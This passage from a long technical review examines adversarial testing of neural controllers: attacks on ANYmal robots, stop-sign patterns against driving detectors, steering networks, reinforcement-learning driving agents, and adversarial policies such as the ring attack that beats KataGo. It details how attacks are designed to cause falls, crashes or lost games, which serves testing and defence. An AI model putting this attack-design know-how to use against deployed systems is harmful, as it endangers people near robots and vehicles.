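A more common choice is to reward the attacker with the negative of the agent's own reward. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the attacker failed to make the robot fall. Much of the walking reward depends on things like following the commanded speed, and a fall only ends the episode, so the attacker can lower the return more by keeping the robot stumbling. For example, if a badly disturbed robot scores −0.5 per step, 1,000 steps of stumbling give an undiscounted return of −500, while a fall after 100 steps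 gives −50. Under a different reward, where the robot still earns points while stumbling, making it fall can also minimize its return, because it loses all the points it would have earned afterwards.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks a simulated ANYmal robot, using the negative of the robot's reward as the attacker's reward to avoid designing one by hand. As with the lander, a lower return does not necessarily mean a crash.

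The auxiliary credit for tilting and shaking mainly saved training time. Without it, the attacker still toppled the robot but needed 650 training iterations instead of 240. Changing the weights also led to different failures. One attacker made the robot's body hit its own front leg, and another overloaded a knee motor.

### Keeping the attack smooth

Attackers trained without the last term tend to jump back and forth between the largest positive and negative values. Real orientation errors drift, so such an attack is weak evidence of how the robot will behave in operation. The penalty uses an upper bound on how much the attacker's output can change. In a network of this type, that bound is the change in the input times the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm measures how strongly it can amplify its input. If the network has two layers, with norms of 3 and 4, a change of 0.01 in the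 observation can shift the attack by at most 0.12.

This limits how sharply the attack responds to what the robot is doing, but doesn't directly limit how fast the attack changes over time. When a foot strikes the ground, the observations change suddenly, and the attack may too. The separate limit on the change per step covers that case.

### Pushes chosen by chance and by search

The clearest comparison with ordinary testing uses the simple controller. In simulation, the robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while horizontal forces of up to 100 N on each axis pushed its body. Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests:

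- a constant push of random size and direction
- random pushes at a rate of one every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, at the same rate
- a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The trained attacker, with the same limit on force, made the robot fall every time.

People did little better than chance at toppling the simulated robot. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to try, using joysticks that controlled both pushes and steering. Three succeeded, and their average times to a fall ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An automated attacker limited to five changes a second, to match the speed of human hands, needed 1.38 seconds.

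Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Keep on Going*, found a similar contrast for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Their attacker alters both the sensor readings and the robot's actions. It receives a small penalty for each step on which it intervenes, so it learns to intervene at moments when the robot is vulnerable. In simulation, policies trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances, but in none when the attacker chose the disturbances within the same limits.

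The ANYmal push experiment, however, did not falsify any sensor readings. The difference between no falls and certain falls shows the benefit of searching for the worst push, and a search limited to real situations has the same benefit. The standard tests were also easy, with the robot walking slowly on flat ground. Ordinary pushes can reveal faults in other robots. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that sideways pulls of 25 to 40 N and sudden shoves of 85 to 100 N on a real four-legged robot made the established controllers fail almost every time.

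### The competition controller in simulation and on the robot

The competition controller was harder to topple. Shi and colleagues trained attackers with every combination of the three channels. Every attacker with two or three channels could make the robot fall, but none with a single channel could.

Orientation readings that were wrong by up to 3° caused no falls on their own. Steering commands combined with forces on the feet did cause falls, with every reading accurate. A tester could therefore have discovered, without falsifying any input, that this controller can fall under small disturbances. The experiment does not show whether the falls with and without false readings come from the same fault.

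Nobody can reproduce the simulated foot forces exactly on a physical robot, so the hardware test used an attacker that controlled only orientation readings and steering. The attack destabilized the real ANYmal on flat ground much as it had the simulated one. To protect the robot, the experimenters stopped the test before it hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the robot kept its balance in simulation and in reality. This weaker run serves as a control, showing that the size of the false reading decided the outcome. The experimenters give no failure rate over repeated hardware runs, and the evidence for force attacks comes entirely from simulation.

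The weakness can also affect controllers that don't use reinforcement learning. An attack with the same ranges toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, under a controller that plans its movements from a physical model.

### Retraining and the second attack

Shi and colleagues next used the attacks for training. For the simple controller, they first let the attacker push sideways in only one direction. They retrained the controller against those pushes and then trained a new attacker that could push both ways. The robot fell again, mainly because of pushes in the direction the first attacker could not use.

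That second success was partly built into the experiment. In another, more informative version, the experimenters trained a controller with random pushes only from roughly the front or the back, leaving it unprepared for pushes from either side. The first attacker found the weakness on one side, and after retraining fixed it, a second attacker found the weakness on the other. Each run of the attack tends to settle on a single strategy, so the first success had revealed only one of two very similar weaknesses.

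Ordinary push tests showed from the start that the controller was vulnerable to sideways pushes. In these tests, Shi and colleagues measured the smallest constant force that topples the robot in each direction. A steady horizontal push has only a direction and a strength, so a tester can cover the possibilities systematically. This becomes impractical when the disturbance has many components and changes 50 times a second.

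The second attack on the competition controller failed. During retraining, the controller had faced the learned attacker in 5% of runs and ordinary random disturbances in the rest. New attackers could not topple it in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as before. The original attack was a valid test, because a controller with the same sensors can withstand it. Its resistance to the second attack is weaker evidence that no faults remain, because Andam and colleagues needed thousands of attackers to expose some weaknesses in simulated robots, and the second attack still did not alter the height measurements.

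Retraining also helped when there was no attacker. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the original competition controller quickly lost its balance when disturbed, while the retrained one recovered. This suggests that some falls under attack have the same cause as falls on difficult ground, although Shi and colleagues give only examples, without counts.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues do provide counts. They tested the real humanoid on five kinds of terrain, 50 times each, with one policy trained on random disturbances and another trained against their attacker. They did not use an attacker during these tests.

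| Terrain | Success after training with random disturbances | Success after training against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The robot also failed in roughly the same places in simulation and in the real world. In simulation, the attacker intervened more often on harder tasks, and in one example it did so just as the robot moved from flat ground to stairs. On the real robot, the policy trained with random disturbances often fell where one terrain met another. The simulated attacks and the real-world tests may have found the same fault, or they may both have picked out the places where walking is hardest. The attacked policy also had further rounds of training, which could explain part of its improvement.

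### How likely is the whole sequence?

Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of meeting such failures in operation is "non-negligible", but their measurements support only the narrower claim that each individual value is plausible. An orientation error near 3° does occur, and an operator could give any one of the steering commands. But the attack is a sequence of errors and commands, each chosen to fit the robot's movement at that moment, and Shi and colleagues do not estimate how often such a sequence would arise.

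The range of an error does not determine how likely a harmful sequence of errors is. An attack might need the error to be in the worst tenth of its values at ten moments in a row. If the errors at those moments are independent, the chance is one in ten billion. If the error has the same range but drifts so slowly that it stays bad once it becomes bad, the chance is close to one in ten. Estimating the probability would require long recordings of real errors, a model of how they change over time, and a count of how often that model produces a sequence as harmful as the attack. A tester could then weight each failure by its probability.

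The attacker also has an advantage over ordinary sensor error, because it observes the robot and picks the error to suit its state. Still, real errors tend to be large when balance is already precarious, because the robot's orientation estimate gets worse when it slips or something pushes it. This makes harmful combinations more likely than if errors and slips were unrelated, though nothing steers a real error in the worst direction.

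Training with more realistic disturbances does not necessarily produce a better controller. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained controllers for hovering four-rotor drones under five levels of wind realism, from still air to detailed atmospheric simulations. The level of realism made little difference, though training with simple gusts gave the best results in every kind of wind. Simple disturbances may therefore be good enough for improving a controller, at least in hover, even though they would be a poor basis for estimating how often it will fail outdoors.

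### Hardware tests without an attacker

Several other hardware tests from 2025 and 2026 used disturbances that people chose by hand. In *RAPTOR* (2025), experimenters hit flying drones with a tool, rested the tool on top of them and aimed a strong fan at them. Under the learned controller, the drones lost altitude but recovered. Such tests show that a controller can handle certain disturbances, but without a search for the worst one they can easily miss it, as the standard push tests on ANYmal did.

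A well-chosen situation can still expose a serious weakness. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, a 2026 paper, compared several ways of training controllers for the humanoid robot TOCABI. The controllers from every method coped with an uneven and slippery laboratory floor. On a gym mat 6 cm thick, every controller trained with ordinary random variation fell, even when the training was repeated, while those trained with added disturbances to the joint torques got across every time.

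Some failures do not involve a fall. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, tested stair-climbing controllers at ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal. The standard controller completed 49 of 50 trips up and down a staircase, but in 33 of them the robot's lower leg struck the stairs. After training that concentrated on conditions with a high predicted risk, there were no such collisions in 50 trips. A test that counts only falls would have passed nearly all the standard controller's runs, and an attacker rewarded only for falls would get no reward for finding these collisions. They were so common that repeated climbing with accurate inputs easily revealed them.

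Ovinnikov and colleagues also give some evidence that random sensor noise can cause more failures on difficult ground. On the hardest mix of simulated terrain, doubling the usual noise raised the failure rate of their best controller from 6.7% to 10.1%.

There is much less evidence from actual use. At the Subterranean Challenge's tunnel event in 2019, a corrupted terrain map caused ANYmal's controller to take wrong actions, according to *CERBERUS* (2022). However, the 2024 attack left the terrain map untouched, and the 2019 controller relied on a physical model instead of reinforcement learning. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) reports that its learned replacement then drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a controller that failed in half of all missions would still complete four without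 a failure one time in 16. Shi and colleagues describe real-world failures of the later competition controller as rare but do not list them, so it is unclear whether any resembled the falls that their attack caused.

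## Driving and navigation: when a wrong output leads to a crash

A badly disturbed walking robot can fall within a second or two. A car on a clear road usually has more time, and a wrong output on one camera frame may do no harm if the next few are right. Many studies of attacks on driving systems still measure success as the share of images a network gets wrong. How well that share predicts crashes depends on how the rest of the system responds to the errors.

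The two main designs for driving systems are modular and end-to-end. In a modular system, a neural network called an object detector finds signs, cars and people in each image. A tracker links the detections from frame to frame, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking. In an end-to-end system, a single network converts camera images into steering commands.

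### How errors fade or build up

Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane, y, changes at each step according to

yₜ₊₁ = k · yₜ + e.

Here e is the sideways error that the network adds at each step, and k is the factor by which the car's response multiplies its offset from the centre of the lane. If k is 0.8, the car removes a fifth of its offset at every step. If k is 1, it makes no correction. If k is 1.1, its response increases the offset, which could happen with a network trained only on pictures taken near the middle of the lane.

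| k | One error of 50 cm, ten steps later | An error of 5 cm at every step, after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 cm off-centre | 24 cm off-centre |
| 1.0 | 50 cm | 75 cm |
| 1.1 | 130 cm | 159 cm |

With k at 0.8, the effect of a single large error almost disappears, and repeated 5 cm errors never move the car more than 25 cm off-centre. With k at 1.1, either kind of error eventually takes the car out of its lane. The direction of the errors matters too. If the 5 cm errors alternate between left and right, a car with k at 1 never gets more than 5 cm off-centre, although their average size is unchanged.

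An attack on every frame can also make the car's corrections wrong, because they rely on the same images. If every image shows the lane half a metre too far to the left, the car will settle half a metre off-centre however well it corrects.

### Stop signs in a complete driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested printed patterns that make a detector miss a stop sign. The pattern is physically on the sign, so the camera image is accurate. The error occurs in the detector, which reports no sign, and the planner then acts on that output.

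They chose the most effective published attack on each of four detectors: RP2 on YOLO v2, SIB on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and FTE on YOLO v5. They also tried FTE on YOLO v3. Earlier studies of these attacks had measured only how often the detector missed the sign.

Wang and colleagues printed full-size signs and filmed them from a passing driver's position, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, to measure the detection rate in each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output, based on the rate measured for that distance. The rest of the system was a standard tracker, the lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and conventional speed and steering controllers. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and a run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

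None of the attacks caused a violation in conditions where the system reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, even though the most successful attack had made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over the distance bands.

The tracker explains most of the difference. It starts tracking an object after several detections in a row (four in Apollo) and drops it only after several misses in a row (six in Apollo). At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop, and between 15 and 20 m from the sign, YOLO v3 detected it in 90.4% of frames under the SIB attack. The simulation treats frames as independent, so at this 9.6% miss rate the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. At a 98% miss rate, it would be 0.98⁶, or 89%. Real misses probably cluster because consecutive frames look alike, so the simulation may make the tracker seem more reliable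 than it would be on a road.

The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign from more than 20 m away. Its average miss rate on that sign over the same nine bands was about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Attributing all the misses to the attack is like blaming a lander's crash on a false altimeter reading without checking that it lands with a correct one.

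### Redesigning the attack

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacker computes the pattern. The pattern has to work at many distances, so the attacker optimizes it over signs of many sizes. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally, but the new attack weighted each size by how many frames the camera would record at that size. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length, so at a constant speed the number of frames with a sign of about size s is proportional to 1/s². For example, the camera records four times as many frames with the sign near 50 pixels wide as near 100.

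It also concentrated on the distances that affect the outcome, from the car's minimum braking distance to the furthest point at which the detector normally finds the sign. Within the minimum braking distance, the car cannot stop in time even if the detector finds the sign.

For the FTE attack on YOLO v5, the redesign changed the miss rates as follows:

| Distance to the sign | Missed frames, original attack | Missed frames, redesigned attack |
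|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the car needs about 20 m to stop, and violations rose from zero to ten in ten runs. At 25 mph, it can wait to brake until the sign is about 10 m away, where the detector still works. At that speed the attack caused one violation in ten runs, and only after a further change that smoothed the pattern. Across all the combinations tested, the violation rate rose from zero to around 70%, while the detector's overall miss rate rose by only about a third. Used alone, the new weights caused violations in only 20% of runs and the new distances in only 28%.

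The original result of zero violations also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, braking at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² increases the stopping distance from 20 m to about 36 m, so the car has to react at a distance where even the original pattern hides the sign almost completely. With this gentler braking, that pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving package. An existing attack that prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt did much better than the stop-sign attacks, causing collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign.

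A frame-level miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the braking distance and the tracker's settings. Wang and colleagues studied a system that relied on its camera. They left open whether the attacks would work on a real car, which might check the camera against other sensors.

### Steering networks on stored images and in a simulator

Frame-level tests overstated the danger in the stop-sign study, but they can badly understate it for end-to-end steering. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of testing the same network, neither of which uses an attack. In *offline* testing, the network receives a stored sequence of images and the tester compares its steering angles with the correct ones. In *online* testing, the network steers a simulated car, so its own errors affect which image it sees next.

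One study tested two publicly available networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 randomly generated scenarios. Testing in a simulator exposed 22 failures of Autumn and 17 of Chauffeur that testing on stored images had missed. No failure appeared only in the stored-image tests.

The larger study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios. The scenarios varied 32 features, such as the weather, the shape of the road and the presence of buildings, and together covered every pair of feature values at least once.

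The offline test counted a failure if the average steering error was at least 2.5°, and the online test counted one if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the steering threshold from the distance threshold. They put a driver's reaction time at 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 22.5 m. Over that distance, a heading error of 2.5° moves the car about a metre sideways.

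| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Failed only in the simulator | Failed only on stored images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

Offline testing found 47% of Autumn's simulator failures, 30% of Komanda's and 21% of Chauffeur's. In two scenarios, only offline testing reported a failure. Both were borderline, and on a longer road the car would probably also have strayed past the limit in the simulator.

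In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. By the same calculation as for the threshold, a steady error of 1° at 30 km/h would take about ten seconds to move the car that far. The average error ignores direction, so errors that steadily push the car to one side count the same as errors that alternate and cancel out.

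Of the 76 offline failures, 74 were also simulator failures, but this overstates how well a large offline error predicts failure in the simulator. The networks failed there in 83% of all cases, so about 63 of the 76 would have matched by chance. A comparison using networks that drive better would be a more informative test. Chauffeur's poor results may also be partly due to the simulated images, on which it tended to make larger errors than on comparable real ones.

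Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the faster offline test would be enough, since a simulator run could take 20 to 30 minutes. Their best rule for predicting when the offline and simulator results would agree was right only 71% of the time. The rules differed between networks. For example, on curved roads Autumn's two results nearly always disagreed, while Chauffeur's agreed slightly more often than not.

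The stop-sign and steering results are consistent because the two kinds of error affect the car differently. Missing a stop sign matters only if the miss lasts too long for the tracker to discard as a short interruption, and only if it happens while the car can still brake in time. A steering error goes directly to the wheels and immediately changes the car's position.

### Attacks that allow for self-correction

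To make an end-to-end car crash, an attacker has to overcome the car's corrections. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) painted coloured rectangles on a simulated road to pull a car off course. They used only stretches of road that the car drove without a traffic violation when the rectangles were absent, so their study had the control that the 71.2% figure lacked.

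A pattern designed for the car's normal path may stop working once the car swerves, because the camera then sees it from a different angle and the network steers back. Yang and colleagues therefore also recorded the view from paths slightly to the left and right. They summed the signed steering changes, so changes in opposite directions cancelled out, and searched separately for patterns that steer the car left and patterns that steer it right.

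With five rectangles, using three paths instead of one raised the average penalty for traffic violations and collisions from 4.17 to 6.65 points, where leaving the lane adds 2 points and hitting another vehicle adds 6. The average deviation from the normal path rose only from 1.23 to 1.33, so testers who measure how far the car strays can still miss a large difference in the consequences.

### Driving agents trained by reinforcement learning

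None of the systems described so far used reinforcement learning. The stop-sign detectors and steering networks learned from labelled images, and the car on the painted road learned by imitating a driver. Steering affects the next image in any car, however it was trained, but the size of the effect may differ for a reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent encounters the results of its own mistakes during training, so it should have more practice recovering from them than a network that learned from recordings of good driving. But many of these agents act directly on each observation and have no tracker to discard a brief error.

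*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence from agents that had to turn left across oncoming traffic in a simulator. Each agent received its own speed and heading, along with the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles, and controlled only its acceleration. An attacker, also a reinforcement learning agent, altered these readings within a fixed limit and earned a reward only when the car crashed. Shi and colleagues similarly rewarded their attacker for making a robot fall.

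The table gives the percentage of turns completed without a collision. PPO and SAC are standard training methods, and FNI is designed to make driving safer but not to resist attacks. DARRL is a 2024 defence that trains against worst-case false readings, and IGCARL is Fan and colleagues' own defence.

| Training method | No attack | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
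| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| FNI | 100 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

Ordinary tests with accurate readings found almost nothing wrong with these five agents, but the attack made three of them crash almost every time. In one run that Fan and colleagues examined step by step, the attack changed the SAC agent's actions considerably from the start, while FNI, DARRL and IGCARL barely reacted on the approach to the intersection. A changed action did not necessarily have an immediate effect, but the changes accumulated. All the plotted agents except IGCARL crashed while crossing the intersection, at around steps 15 to 20.

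In the last two rows, both defended agents did better when the attacker's limit rose from 0.03 to 0.05. This is odd because an attacker with a limit of 0.05 can use any attack allowed at 0.03, so its best attack must be at least as harmful. If the same agents faced both limits, the search at 0.05 missed more harmful attacks that the search at 0.03 had found, and 87.2% overstates IGCARL's resistance. Separate training for each limit could also explain the pattern.

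Fan and colleagues also measured how much each agent's action changed when they slightly altered single observations in the direction to which the agent was most sensitive. Among the agents without their defence, one trained with a method called TD3 seemed the most stable. This test did not reveal that the agent completed only 5.3% of turns under the strongest attack, or that it crashed in 22.3% of turns even with accurate readings.

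The damage from false readings also depended on traffic density. With the weakest attack, density made little difference to any agent. At a limit of 0.03, the PPO, SAC and TD3 agents did worse in dense traffic than in light. As the attack grew stronger still, the FNI agent's success rate in dense traffic fell from around 80% to below 10%. Tests that use only light traffic could therefore understate an agent's sensitivity to sensor errors.

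### A defence under random sensor noise

Fan and colleagues next replaced the attacker with random errors to simulate ordinary sensor noise. They concluded that DARRL's resistance to attacks did not carry over well to this noise. In a few cases the noise changed DARRL's action by more than 0.2, while it never changed IGCARL's by more than 0.15.

This evidence is thin because it covers changes in acceleration but includes no collision counts. Fan and colleagues expect an uncomfortable ride more than serious accidents. The other results in this section show that an occasional wrong action may have no lasting effect.

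The noise was also much weaker than the attack. The attacker could change every reading by up to 0.05, while the noise had a total length of 0.05 spread over about 20 readings, typically around 0.01 each. DARRL's larger reactions to such small errors are a reason to test defended agents with noise as well as attacks, preferably at the same size and measuring collisions. IGCARL was also trained against an attacker and stayed steadier, so the weakness may be specific to DARRL's method rather than to adversarial training in general.

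### Small cars and a rover

Two studies from 2026 ran the tests on physical machines, though both used networks trained on recorded driving data rather than by reinforcement learning. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) altered the images inside the software of a small road-following car. In each 13-second run, the car drove normally for five seconds and under attack for eight. They did ten runs for each kind of attack and measured how far the steering differed from its normal average.

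| Condition | Average steering deviation | Drop in frames processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.018 | – |
| Delayed images, otherwise unaltered | 0.067 | 75.4% |
| Random image noise | 0.196 | 1.2% |
| Fast gradient attack, one step | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| False lane lines projected on the road | 0.274 | none |
| Projected gradient attack, ten steps | 0.419 | 68.5% |

The ten-step attack ran on the car's own processor and slowed it so much that the car was also steering by old images. Delay alone caused a much smaller deviation, so the altered images probably caused most of the deviation during the attack.

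The table's comparison with random noise does not show how much the search for harmful pixels added. The gradient attacks could change each pixel by nearly 60 of 255 grey levels, far more than the single grey level that ruined agents in Atari games. The ten-step attack also started from a random change within that limit, and its ten steps together could move each pixel by only a tenth of the limit, so most of the disturbance may have been random.

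The projected lines are closer to a scenario test, because the camera accurately recorded what was on the road. They disturbed the steering about as much as the one-step attack did. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the car left its lane, hit anything or recovered, so we can't tell from their results which of these disturbances is most dangerous.

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (October 2026), Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta counted failures in tests of a four-wheeled rover that follows a taped track by camera. They looked for one pattern of up to ten noisy spots that changes the steering across 51 varied scenes, instead of computing a new attack for each frame. The spots cover less than 10% of the image and stay in the same place as the rover moves, like dirt on a lens. The search favours patterns that change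 the steering a lot while altering few pixels.

Sohail and colleagues then ran the patterns in a simulator and counted how many made the rover leave the track. In the median search, 50% of the patterns designed for a single image succeeded, compared with 57.5% of those designed for all 51. The success rate rose to 70% when the search focused on the parts of the image that most influenced the steering.

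Some of the remaining 30% altered very few pixels and may have been weak. Another possible reason is that the search measured the average size of the steering change and ignored its direction. A pattern that pushes the rover left in one scene and right in the next can score well without taking it off the track. Summing the signed changes, as Yang and colleagues did, would give such patterns lower scores.

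Sohail and colleagues tested 60 patterns on the real rover, 30 of which had caused failures in the simulator. Of those 30, 95% also made the real rover leave the track, but they accounted for only 67% of the real failures. Given the equal split, this would mean that nearly half of the patterns that looked harmless in simulation were harmful in reality. They ran each pattern only once on the real rover, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

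## Go and simulated sports: opponents that expose hidden faults

An opponent in a game can change what an agent observes by making moves, whereas an attacker needs access to a rover's lens or software to put noisy spots into its camera image. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained against one particular agent, the victim, to find behaviour that the victim handles badly. The victim's observations are accurate, but it saw nothing like them in training.

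The victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. Let T(s, a, v) be the next state when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v. The attacker then faces a single-player problem,

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's policy in state s,

which any ordinary reinforcement learning method can work on.

### Simulated sports

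In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned sports by *self-play*, here competing against older versions of their opponents. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million and was rewarded only for winning. It could see the victim's actions but not the inside of its network.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an attacker playing as the blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes something similar in a penalty shoot-out, where the striker stamped its feet, waved an arm and toppled over.

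To test whether any strange opponent would confuse the runner, Gleave and colleagues pitted it against one blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games. In the penalty shoot-out, such opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so strangeness alone explains more of the result there.

They also fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value. This blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the attacker in 99%. A runner with the same body could therefore pass the test, so the test was valid. The result also shows that the attack worked through what the runner saw.

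The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player who falls loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. Attackers did much worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim, 15 instead of 24. Four-legged bodies are presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint positions.

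Retraining the runner against a mixture of the attacker and the normal blocker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A new attacker then won at least as often as the first had, but it did so by lying where the runner would trip over it. The retraining seems to have fixed one fault but left a more ordinary one.

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, recommends testing safety-critical policies by adversarial attack. The victims had done well against normal and random opponents, and a person designing hard cases by hand would probably not have thought of an opponent flailing on the floor. An attacker's success also gives a lower bound on the victim's *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent could do against the victim than against perfect play.

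The advice is harder to apply outside zero-sum games. Even the best possible driver may be unable to avoid someone determined to crash into them, so a collision in such a test may not reveal a fault in the agent. Gleave and colleagues chose competitive games for this reason.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated athletes were worse at their sports than people are, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then looks ahead from the promising moves, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

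In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The attackers started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as they improved.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It led the program to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

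A second attacker exposed a more serious fault by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

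This attacker lost to human amateurs, so it could beat KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. A defeat by a better player would have shown only that KataGo plays imperfectly.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests a cause in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published in March 2026. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. One rule of thumb distinguishes real eyes from false ones by the corners around them, but it can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in the training games, so the network seems to apply patterns that work for ordinary groups. Wang and colleagues found some evidence inside the network for a specific fault. When they broke a ring by changing one stone, the network's activity changed sharply in a few places at one layer, and later training against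 the attack altered activity in the same places.

Wang and colleagues also discuss a 2022 attack by Lan and colleagues that changed KataGo's input. It added two moves to the board that barely affected who was winning, and KataGo then played badly when its search was limited to fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. The ring attack needed no altered record and worked against far more search. It is an adversarial test, but the failures it finds are functional, because KataGo received the correct board throughout.

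### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players repeated the attack against more of the leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

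A pixel attack is a list of numbers computed for one network, and a person can learn little from it about what the network gets wrong. Pelrine could not compute such an attack during a game, so he followed a simple plan of getting the program to build a ring and then surrounding it. The plan kept working in positions that differed from game to game, which is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the failure. *ProbeAgent* uses the same logic when it keeps a suspected trigger and changes the rest of the task.

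Games played by hand also showed that the fault extends beyond KataGo. The computer attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It chose moves by predicting KataGo's replies, but the other programs replied differently. People could adapt, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero even when the program used 100,000 visits per move.

### Why ordinary play missed it

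Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. Self-play was unlikely to expose it, because if a network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, an opponent with the same network makes the same mistake and has no reason to attack the ring.

Strength ratings are even less sensitive. Suppose two programs are equally strong except that one has the fault, and that a ring decides one game in 10,000. The faulty program's win rate drops from 50% to 49.995%, a loss of about 0.03 points on the Elo rating scale. It would take about 100 million games to reduce the statistical error to the size of that drop. A rating is also a single number, so it can't represent an attacker that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

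### Retrained programs and retrained attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but new attackers still won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) attacked the networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The earlier results below come from Wang and colleagues.

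| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
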